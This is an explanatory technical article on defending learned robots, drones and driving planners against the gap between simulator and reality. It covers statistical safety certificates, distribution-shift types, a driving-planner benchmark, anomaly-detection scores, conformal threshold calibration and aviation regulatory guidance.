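# Anomaly detection and distributionally robust optimisation as defences against the gap between simulator and reality

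## What a safety result from a simulator does and does not show

A safety result from a simulator covers less than it appears to, because the simulator differs from the real world. Anomaly detection and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) are two ways to protect learned systems, such as robots, drones and vehicles, from these differences. Anomaly detection watches for unfamiliar conditions during use and triggers a safe response. DRO prepares the system beforehand for the worst case among many possible environments.

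The thing being tested is usually a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Engineers often train and test policies in simulation because a simulated crash does no damage and a computer can simulate thousands of missions overnight. The nominal distribution is the mix of situations (street layouts, weather, other road users) and dynamics (how the vehicle and the things around it move) that the simulator produces. The deployment distribution is the mix that the system meets in the real world. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the two distributions, and the term also refers to the loss of performance that this difference causes.

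A certificate is a statement, proved or estimated under stated assumptions, that a policy's failure probability or expected cost stays below a limit. Few deployed policies have a certificate that applies outside the simulator. According to *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), people currently decide whether to deploy a policy using unquantified judgment or trial runs of a policy not yet known to be safe.

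### Three forms of certificate

The simplest certificate comes from counting failures. Suppose a delivery drone completes 3,000 simulated flights without a crash. If its crash probability per simulated flight were $q$, the chance of 3,000 clean flights would be $(1-q)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.1%. The engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below about 0.1%. The 95% describes the procedure, which over many repetitions gives a limit that is too low at most one time in twenty.

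Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the general rule. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper limit on the failure probability, at confidence $1-\delta$, is the largest value for which $k$ or fewer failures would still happen with probability at least $\delta$. The rule works for any policy and any simulator, however complex, because it uses only whether each run succeeded. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator matches the real system exactly. Vincent and colleagues say that these assumptions will never hold exactly in practice.

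Counting also requires fresh runs. An engineer who tunes a policy on 1,000 environments and then counts its failures on the same 1,000 will get a flattering number. Learning theory offers a certificate that allows for the tuning. In the PAC-Bayes framework (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the engineer works with a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy, fixes a starting distribution $P_0$ before seeing any data, and lets training move it to a new distribution $P$. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, carried this over to robots. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training environments,

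$$C_{\mathcal D}(P) \;\le\; C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $C_S$ is the average cost on the training environments and $C_{\mathcal D}$ is the expected cost on new ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the policies from their starting point. The limit is therefore looser when the policies are heavily fitted to the examples, and it tightens as the number of environments grows. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the square-root term adds at least 6.6 percentage points, even if training leaves the policies unchanged.

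Majumdar and colleagues tested the idea on a small drone dodging cylinders. From 1,000 simulated environments they obtained a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. The flights are consistent with the guarantee but too few to confirm it, since 18 out of 20 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of only 72%. The team also made the transfer easier by fitting the simulator's flight model to measurements of the actual drone and by computing its "depth sensor" readings from a motion-capture system, which left out the errors of a real sensor.

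More recently, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, adapted the bound to reinforcement learning, where each data point depends on the one before. Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-DP*, applied it to diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise step by step. Their bound limits the error in removing noise, but not how often the robot drops the object. Engineers can also use such bounds as a baseline for detecting change. As certificates, however, all of these bounds require the risk in training and the risk in use to refer to the same distribution, as *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) states.

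*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that simulations can check only finitely many encounters between two aircraft on a collision course, so it uses reachability analysis, a method of formal proof that does not rely on sampling. The analyst takes a whole set of states and computes an outer limit on what the neural network could command from any of them. The analyst then uses the equations of motion to find the set of states that could follow, and repeats the process. If none of these sets includes a collision, no encounter within the model can end in one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a probabilistic version of the method and puts the probability of a near mid-air collision below 0.0605 "with respect to the dynamics model".

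That qualification matters in practice. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes a drone controller with a mathematical proof of stability. The proof splits the drone's motion into a linear part and a remainder, which contains nonlinear effects, modelling errors and outside disturbances, and it covers only the linear part. In a flight cage, a real drone using this controller completed its course slowly, but it failed once the team switched on a high-power fan. The proof was correct, but it did not cover disturbances such as the fan.

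### How 0.1% can become 2.1%

Certificates of all three forms describe the world inside the simulator or the model. How much can the real failure rate differ? The answer depends on a measure of distance between two distributions, and the most convenient for this purpose is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A \, |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any single event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. A crash is one such event, so the crash probability under the deployment distribution can exceed the one under the nominal distribution by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.02, the certified upper bound on crash probability for the drone with 3,000 clean simulated flights is 0.1% plus 2%, or 2.1%.

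Something as ordinary as a gust of wind can produce this worst case. For example, 98% of real flights might look exactly like simulated ones, while the other 2% meet a gust that the simulator never produces and that always brings the drone down. The crash rate is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, which is again about 2.1%. An operator who expected one crash in a thousand flights would see one in about 48.

More simulation barely changes the figure. Thirty thousand clean flights would bring the total to 2.01%, and three million to 2.0001%. The 2% stays because every simulated flight comes from the nominal distribution and so gives no information about how far away the deployment distribution is. The 0.02 has to come from another source. Vincent and colleagues add a similar term to their own limits and concede that choosing its size may be difficult. (They use the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,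 which counts only shifts towards higher cost but gives the same addition for a pass-or-fail outcome.) Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training, may shrink the distance but does not measure it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) takes a more direct approach and bounds the simulator's error with a stated confidence.

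The distance applies to whole runs, so small errors in the dynamics add up. If simulated and real motion differ by 0.0004 in total variation at each control step, the distance can reach 0.02 over 50 steps, which is one second of flight for a controller that acts 50 times a second.

Extra simulated runs can even make a safety bound less reliable if it doesn't account for the gap between simulator and reality. Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time in simulation and 3% of the time in reality. After 100 simulated runs with one failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7%, which is above the real rate. After 10,000 runs with 100 failures, the limit is about 1.2%, which is below the real rate. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which a bound that estimates the simulator's failure rate more precisely is also more sensitive to a shift.

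Other kinds of overconfidence can be corrected statistically. If an engineer compares 100 policies, gives each its own 95% upper limit on failure rate and picks the policy with the lowest limit, that limit will tend to be low partly by chance. In the worst case, when the policies are equally good, it has only a 0.6% probability of holding. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by requiring higher confidence from each limit, which raises the limit for 3,000 runs without a failure from 0.1% to about 0.25%. More runs will bring the limit back down.

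Curcio and colleagues found that policies certified in one simulator could fail in another. Besides the linear controller, they trained neural policies in stages. A policy could leave a stage only after a statistical check found no violation, which limits the failure probability to 1% with 99% confidence. By the counting rule, 459 runs without a violation are enough for this. When the team moved the two first-stage drone policies into a more detailed simulator, neither completed the course, and one crashed after a promising start. This may be partly because the course took the drone outside the small set of starting states that the first-stage certificate covered, but the experiment does not separate this from the change in physics. Policies from the last stage, certified over a far larger set of states, flew well on the real drone, with and without the fan. A certificate from simulation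 can therefore be informative about reality, but the 1% bound did not distinguish the policies that transferred from those that failed, since both sets had passed the same check.

### Four kinds of shift

A simulator can differ from the world in several distinct ways, and a single distance between the two doesn't distinguish them. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution" data, and they use a delivery drone to work through the problem. Most of the cases below come from their paper.

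A drone's sensor inputs can change between training and flight. For example, a team might train the vision system on daytime images and then fly the drone at night, over the same streets and under the same physics. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same.

The same command can produce a different motion as the drone's motors slowly wear out, or when the drone carries a heavy parcel in a wind that nobody modelled. A learned model of the drone's dynamics can then become dangerously inaccurate, even if the cameras show nothing unusual.

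How often situations occur can change too. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Such a change can affect a certificate even if the system behaves exactly as before in every situation. Suppose a drone crashes in 2% of its flights over crowded streets and in 0.05% of all others. If crowded streets make up 1% of the simulated flights, the overall crash rate is about 0.07%. In a city where they make up 30%, it is about 0.64%, nine times higher. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.29, so the general formula would allow for a crash rate of more than 29%. This bound is valid but very pessimistic here, because it allows for a crash in every one of the 29% of flights that differ.

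Finally, the simulator may lack a situation altogether. The situation then has a nominal probability of zero, and no number of simulated runs will include it. This fault is hard to notice in driving simulators that replay recorded traffic. For example, if a parked lorry hid a cyclist from the sensors of the car that made the recording, the cyclist is missing from the data. A simulated car that takes a slightly different path can then drive through the spot where the cyclist stood, and the test will record a safe run.

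In practice these shifts occur together, and the operator causes some of them. If a company collects data about other aircraft with a slow, cautious drone and then relies on that data to fly fast, the other aircraft will react differently, and the company's models of their behaviour will be wrong.

### A measured case: Shift and Drift

A benchmark for driving planners, the programs that choose a car's path once its surroundings are known, shows how large the loss can be. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners in two ways without retraining them. Researchers had trained or tuned all five on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives from North America and Singapore with its own simulator.

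The first test used traffic filmed from above by drones and converted into nuPlan's format. This gave 1,182 scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. They included many more pedestrians and cyclists than the planners' usual scenarios, and filming from above removed the blind spots of a car's own sensors. The second test used the usual nuPlan scenarios but added noise to the car's acceleration and steering. One type of noise was independent from moment to moment, while the other drifted, so that an error persisted for about half a second, as it might with a crosswind or a misaligned wheel.

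Each planner receives a score out of 100. A serious safety violation sets a scenario's score to zero. Otherwise, the score averages measures such as progress, comfort and distance from other road users. In the results in the table, other road users replay their recorded movements.

| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities | Familiar cities, strong drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driver | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | – |
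| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation of human drivers | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| PLUTO | imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.4 |
| PlanTF | imitation of human drivers | 84.3 | 34.0 | 42.7 |

Four of the planners score within four points of one another in the familiar cities, so those scores give little basis for choosing between them. In the new cities, the best of the four scores about twice as high as the worst. Munich was hardest for Diffusion Planner, which scored 21.5 there, 76% below its score in the familiar cities. Drifting noise did more damage to all five planners than independent noise of the same nominal strength, in which an error at one moment does not carry over to the next. Diffusion Planner, for example, still scored 63.4 under independent noise.

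A planner can score low without causing a crash. PDM-Closed covered only about half the distance that the human driver did, mostly because it drove too cautiously, but it avoided causing a collision in 89% of the new scenarios, the same rate as CaRL. Even so, these two planners were the safest, and each caused a collision in about one scenario in nine.

Canevaro and colleagues loosened several of the benchmark's scoring thresholds for the new cities, such as the minimum time to collision, which they cut from 1 second to 0.5, because the human driver would have scored only about 65 under the original ones. Looser thresholds can only raise a score, so the planners' scores would have fallen further without the change. The human score is high partly because the team discarded recordings in which the human driver broke the main safety rules. The new cities also bring both unfamiliar situations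 and changes in how often familiar ones occur, and the results cannot separate the two effects. The benchmark does not test sensor shift, because the planners receive the positions of objects instead of camera images. The most important limit is that both tests take place inside a simulator. They measure the difference between one set of recordings and another, or between smooth and noisy control, as a stand-in for the sim-to-real gap, so the planners could do better or worse on real roads than in these tests.

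### Three views

Researchers draw different conclusions from results like these. Those who favour anomaly detection accept that the simulator will be wrong somewhere and rely on a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions during use and hands control to a fallback, such as stopping or calling a person. Those who favour DRO want to allow for the error in advance by designing and certifying the policy against every distribution within a chosen distance of the nominal one. A third group trusts only data from the real system. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives their reason, which is that the gap rules out rigorous conclusions about real performance from simulation alone.

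## The first view: detect unfamiliar conditions while the system runs

People who favour anomaly detection argue that no list of differences between simulator and reality will ever be complete. Engineers can vary the wind, light and traffic in a simulator, but only in ways that somebody thought of. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a survey from the University of York, starts from the premise that a safety claim applies only within the system's operational design domain (ODD). This is the set of conditions, such as weather, speed and type of road, that engineers designed the system for. The system therefore needs a monitor that detects when it leaves that domain, while there is still time to do something safer.

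The drone in the previous section crashed on about 2.1% of real flights because 2% of them met a gust missing from the simulator. Suppose it had a detector that recognised nine gusts in ten early enough to land safely. The crash rate would fall to 0.98 × 0.1% + 2% × 0.1, or about 0.3%, which is one flight in 335 instead of one in 48. The designers would not need to know in advance that gusts would affect 2% of flights, or even that gusts were the danger.

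The drone will also break off some ordinary flights because of false alarms. The benefit depends almost entirely on the detector recognising nine in ten gusts. If it recognised only half, the crash rate would be about 1.1%.

Unfamiliar inputs can also occur inside the design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside its design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may have had too few images to learn it. The network may also fail on a sign that the training images covered well, because the training settings with the best overall score happened to perform poorly on that sign. An anomaly detector that only compares inputs with the training data can catch the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it will treat the well-covered sign as normal.

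### From input to alarm

A detector runs alongside the policy and checks the sensor input $x$, often many times a second. The input might be a camera image or a reading of the drone's position and speed. The detector computes a single number, the score $s(x)$, which engineers design to be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. If $s(x)$ exceeds a fixed threshold $\tau$, the detector raises an alarm, which triggers the fallback.

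Some detectors take their score from the neural network that already does the main job, such as recognising pedestrians. This adds little computation, but Hodge and colleagues point out that the detector's performance then depends on the network's. Other detectors use a separate model, which provides a more independent check but requires more computation.

### Six scores

A network that sorts images into $K$ classes first condenses each image into a list of numbers called features. It then turns the features into one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and converts these into probabilities that add up to 1, using a formula called the softmax. The simplest score uses the largest of the probabilities:

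$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x), \qquad p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) score rises when the network is unsure which class to choose. In a comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, no score was best on every dataset and network, but MSP was best overall.

Its weakness is that a network can be sure of itself for bad reasons. The energy score uses the overall size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

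$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits 8, 2 and 2 for a clear image of a pedestrian, and 2, −4 and −4 for an odd shadow. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get a top probability of 99.5% and the same MSP score. Their energies are −8.0 and −2.0, so a threshold between those values would flag the shadow.

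The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. Engineers calculate the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class in the training data, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features normally vary. The score is the squared distance from the input's features $\phi(x)$ to the nearest class average:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k \, (\phi(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_k)$$

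The matrix makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, a displacement of 1 adds 100 to the score, whereas the same displacement in an uncorrelated feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 1.

A detector doesn't need classes at all if engineers fit a generative model, which is a model $p_\theta$ of how probable each input is, to normal data. The score is then the negative log-likelihood:

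$$s_{\text{gen}}(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

The model can be a simple mixture of bell curves, which one team in the York survey fitted to records of a healthy robot. For images, researchers often use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and tries to rebuild it. They use the rebuilding error as the score because they expect the network to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly.

Ensemble disagreement requires several networks, $f_1, \dots, f_M$, which engineers train on the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the training data settled the answer and to differ elsewhere, so the score measures their spread around their average $\bar f$:

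$$s_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_m(x) - \bar f(x) \rVert^2$$

Hodge and colleagues regard such ensembles as adequate for testing and for less critical systems, but not for most safety-critical uses at run time.

None of these scores will react to a worn motor if engineers apply them only to camera images. To detect a change in dynamics, engineers use a model $\hat f$ that predicts the next state of the robot, $x_{t+1}$, from its current state $x_t$ and command $u_t$. They then score the prediction error, with $\Sigma$ now describing the errors that are normal:

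$$s_{\text{dyn}}(t) = e_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} e_t, \qquad e_t = x_{t+1} - \hat f(x_t, u_t)$$

Suppose the model predicts that a burst of thrust will add 0.20 metres per second to a drone's climb, but the drone gains only 0.15. If errors in normal flight have a standard deviation of 0.01, this error is five standard deviations, and the score is 5² = 25. This score can be computed only after the drone has moved. Hodge and colleagues describe a system for autonomous ships that gives some earlier warning by predicting the vessel's next state with a simulated twin and checking whether that state would be unfamiliar.

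The table sets the scores against three of the four kinds of shift from the previous section.

| Score | Changed sensor inputs | Changed dynamics | Situation missing from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | if the classifier becomes unsure | no | if the classifier becomes unsure |
| Energy | if the logits shrink | no | if the logits shrink |
| Mahalanobis distance | if the features move | no | if the features move |
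| Generative-model likelihood | yes, if the change makes inputs improbable | only if the model covers motion | yes, if the new inputs are improbable |
| Ensemble disagreement | if the networks differ | only if the networks predict motion | if the networks differ |
| One-step prediction error | only if it upsets the estimate of the state | yes | only if it alters the motion |

A score that treats inputs one at a time cannot detect the remaining kind of shift, a change in how often familiar situations occur. In the earlier example, crowded streets made up 1% of simulated flights and 30% of real ones. Each crowded street looks normal, so the change appears only in the total. Out of 50 real flights, about 15 should involve crowded streets, compared with zero or one in simulation. Detectors for this kind of shift compare a batch of recent data with the training data, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov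 test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They need many flights before they can raise an alarm.

Newer detectors often use features from large models that link images to text, such as CLIP. The York survey includes one for cars that lets engineers describe the normal scene in words, such as clear, bright and open roads, and flags scenes that deviate from the description. In another study in the survey, CLIP separated familiar images from similar but unfamiliar ones with over 90% accuracy when researchers gave it only the names of the unfamiliar classes. That helps when engineers can name what might turn up, but advocates of detection say nobody can do this in full.

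### Thresholds and conformal calibration

A score has no effect until somebody chooses a threshold. Conformal calibration sets it so that the false-alarm rate has a guaranteed limit $\alpha$, whatever the score and however its values are distributed. The engineer collects $n$ inputs from normal operation that played no part in training, calculates their scores and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

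$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose an engineer has 199 normal scores and wants at most 5% false alarms. Then $k$ is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

This is because a new input of the same kind as the 199 normal ones is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked together. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Setting the threshold at the 189th score, the nearest to 95% of 199, would leave 11 places above it and give a false-alarm rate of 5.5%.

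By the same argument, 199 scores can support a limit no lower than 1/200, or 0.5%, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 scores. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With any particular set of 199 scores, the real false-alarm rate will typically lie between 2% and 8%.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as one input. A detector that checks ten images a second makes 6,000 checks in a ten-minute flight, so a 5% limit per image allows about 300 false alarms. The usual remedy is to calibrate on whole flights. The engineer records the highest score in each of 199 normal flights and uses the 190th smallest of these scores as the alarm threshold. The 5% limit then applies to the chance of any false alarm during a flight.

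Conformal calibration limits false alarms but does not show how many dangerous conditions the detector misses. A detector that ignored its input and gave random scores would satisfy the same 5% limit while missing 95% of dangerous conditions. In the drone example, calibration can limit the share of ordinary flights that the drone breaks off, but it does not show whether the detector recognises nine gusts in ten or one in ten.

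The guarantee also assumes that the calibration data resemble normal use. If engineers calibrate on simulated flights, the 5% limit applies only to simulated flights. When the total variation distance between simulated and real flights is 0.02, false alarms can reach 7%. If the real camera adds a little grain to every image and the simulator doesn't, the distance may be close to 1, and the detector may raise an alarm on nearly every real flight. Calibrating on ordinary real flights avoids this, but the operator then has to fly the drone before the detector is ready.

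### Thresholds for threats that nobody has seen

Adding examples of trouble to the normal data might give a better threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. They built 24 monitors by combining three sets of small images, two network designs and four scores, including maximum softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance. They tested each monitor on nine threats, one at a time: three datasets of unfamiliar classes, three changes to the image such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, in which an attacker alters an image slightly to make the network misclassify it. Each monitor had to reject the network's wrong answers and accept its right ones.

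The team tuned each threshold on four datasets. The best thresholds came from ordinary images plus examples of the threat the monitor was about to face. Engineers seldom have such examples, and those who did would normally have used them to train the network. For an engineer who does not know the threat in advance, tuning on ordinary images alone worked at least as well as adding the eight other threats as a stand-in. The mixture of threats spread the scores so widely that the tuned threshold could be too low or too high, depending on which measure of success the team used.

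These results weaken the case for the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the usual measure of how good a detector is. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A high value means that a good threshold exists, but people may not be able to find it before the threat appears. Dang and colleagues suspect that earlier evaluations were too favourable for this reason.

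Their study also compared a tuned threshold with the common choice of accepting 95% of normal cases, which is close to conformal calibration with a 5% limit. The 95% threshold produced fewer false alarms, as expected, but it caught fewer wrong answers and did worse on measures that balance misses against false alarms, even when the other threshold was tuned only on ordinary images. The study compares rankings across 216 combinations of monitor and threat, all on small images, so an engineer cannot use it to estimate how many crashes a badly placed threshold would cause.

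### A recent test on runway images

Three of the same researchers have since worked on a problem closer to a real vehicle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, which showed 79 runways that were not in the training images.

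The team built three monitors. A position monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a permitted cone of landing approaches, for example within 3 nautical miles and with no more than 10 degrees of roll. An image monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training set. A network monitor compared the values in the layer just before the network's output with those from correct detections in training.

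The table gives results as percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
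| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the errors that got through, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so, and the network had been correct on about three quarters of those. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught nearly as many errors. Only the network monitor did clearly better than chance. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the network was still wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

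Comparison with chance is a slightly unfair way to judge the position monitor, which is meant to stop the system outside the conditions it was designed for, even when the network is right. The error rate also reflects a strict standard, because a detection counted as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70%.

The team then damaged the test images. Under strong defocus blur, the network was wrong on 62% of images and the image monitor rejected every image. Under the mildest random noise, the monitor rejected 99.8% of images, although the network still handled 68% of them correctly. This many false alarms is to be expected when the limits come from clean synthetic images. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled, to 39%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of images, the same share as before the damage.

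The test images were all synthetic. The dataset also includes real landing footage, but the team left it out because the network had trained only on synthetic images. The experiment therefore tested the monitors only on artificial damage, not on images from a real aircraft's camera.

### What safety engineers and regulators ask of a monitor

Safety engineers include a monitor in a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues ask developers to write measurable requirements for the detector at the start, when they define the design domain. Such a requirement states a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, since "a robust detector" is too vague to test. Conformal calibration can control only the false-alarm rate, so developers have to measure the detection rate by testing the detector on examples of the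 conditions it should flag.

They also warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". Some studies in their survey treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of the whole system's safety, but a car may handle a new situation well and fail in a familiar one. Even a component that is right 99% of the time can leave serious hazards in the remaining 1%. Safety depends on how an error spreads through the rest of the system, and most research on detectors evaluates only the component.

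Hodge and colleagues think one detector is rarely enough. A lighting failure in a warehouse changes a robot's inputs within a second, while plant growth changes an agricultural robot's inputs over weeks. A blurred road sign calls for a different response from a sign the car has never seen. Some unfamiliar objects share their texture and shape with familiar ones, so a detector that relies on those features will confuse the two. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle differences can make it more fragile under harmless noise. Hodge and colleagues therefore want monitors for the sensors, the surroundings, the network's outputs and its response time, and they want alarms to feed back into retraining and the safety case. They report that few researchers have verified detectors for safety-critical use, and that standard benchmarks exist mainly for images.

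In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) turned similar concerns into design objectives for companies seeking approval of machine learning systems. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the design domain and whether its outputs stay within the expected performance. It should also indicate how confident it is in each output and monitor whether that confidence stays at the specified level. The monitoring results should be recorded so that accident investigators can use them and the manufacturer can detect a slow drift in the inputs.

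EASA asks for checks on both the range and the distribution of inputs. A range check would catch an aircraft that approaches the runway at 12 degrees of roll when the limit is 10. Only a distribution check would reveal that most approaches now come in at 9 degrees when the training data centred on zero. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center interpret the guidance as requiring such supervision during operation.

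None of these monitoring objectives sets a permitted rate of false alarms or misses. The paper describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the paper gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into requirements for a neural network.

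EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user is remote or absent. With nobody present, an alarm cannot simply hand control to a pilot, so the system needs a fallback it can carry out alone.

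## Detectors that test whether the system still performs as certified

An operator who holds a certificate can check whether the failure rate is still below the certified limit, which is a narrower test than whether conditions look unfamiliar. This is the stronger form of the first view because harmless novelty does not trigger an alarm. For example, a delivery drone that reaches a district of yellow houses need not land if it flies there as safely as anywhere else.

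The unfamiliarity of a system's inputs is only a rough guide to its performance. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) changed the conditions around a robot and predicted the policy's success rate from the share of starting images that an anomaly detector flagged. The predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

### A test built on the PAC-Bayes bound

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count new environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost there, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher than in training.

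The method starts with a certificate. The PAC-Bayes bound described earlier limits the average cost of a whole distribution of policies, so checking it in the real world would mean trying out many policies. Farid and colleagues use a version that holds for one policy $\pi$, drawn once from the trained distribution $P$ and then kept. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $m$ training environments and the draw,

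$$C_{\mathcal D}(\pi) \;\le\; \overline{C} = C_S(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}$$

The Rényi divergence $D_2$ does the same job here as the KL divergence did before.

The robot then runs in $n$ new environments and records its average cost $C_{S'}$. If nothing has become worse, the expected cost is still at most $\overline{C}$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. It gives a limit on the p-value, which is the probability of seeing an average cost at least this high by chance:

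$$p \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-2n\,(C_{S'} - \overline{C})^2\right) \quad \text{when } C_{S'} > \overline{C}$$

Suppose the certified limit on a robot arm's failure rate is 0.1 and the arm fails in 5 of 10 real grasps. The observed rate of 0.5 exceeds the limit by 0.4, so the p-value is at most exp(−2 × 10 × 0.4²), or about 0.04. That is below the usual 5% level, so the detector raises an alarm. With four failures, the bound would be about 0.17 and the detector would not raise an alarm.

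A second version of the test subtracts a safety margin from the observed cost:

$$\Delta = C_{S'} - \overline{C} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

It raises an alarm if $\Delta$ is positive, and its false-alarm rate is at most $\delta + \delta'$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\delta' = 0.04$, the same 5 failures in 10 give a margin of 0.401 and do not quite trigger an alarm. This version is slightly less sensitive, but it also gives a guaranteed all-clear when the observed cost is well below a lower limit on the training cost. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, it returns "unknown".

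Farid and colleagues describe this as a guarantee against both false alarms and misses. It limits false all-clears, but an operator who receives "unknown" may still be in danger. For a very reliable system, an all-clear is very hard to obtain. If a drone crashes on 0.1% of simulated flights, an all-clear requires the real crash rate plus the margin to be at most 0.1%. With $\delta' = 0.04$, that takes at least 1.6 million real flights without a crash.

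### Mugs, bowls and wind

The team first tried the method on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up mugs. It trained the policy on 500 mugs of random sizes and counted a grasp as successful if the arm lifted the mug by 10 centimetres without the palm touching it. The certified limit on the failure rate was 0.1, with 99% confidence. (With only 500 examples, the formula above cannot give a limit below 0.14, so the published figure presumably comes from a tighter version of the bound.)

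When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detectors raised an alarm after 4 bowls in simulation and after 3 with a real arm. Mugs from the training distribution caused no alarm. The researchers also spread real mugs over increasingly wide areas, with ten grasps for each width. The real arm's detectors first raised an alarm when the area was 0.5 metres across, compared with 0.4 metres in simulation.

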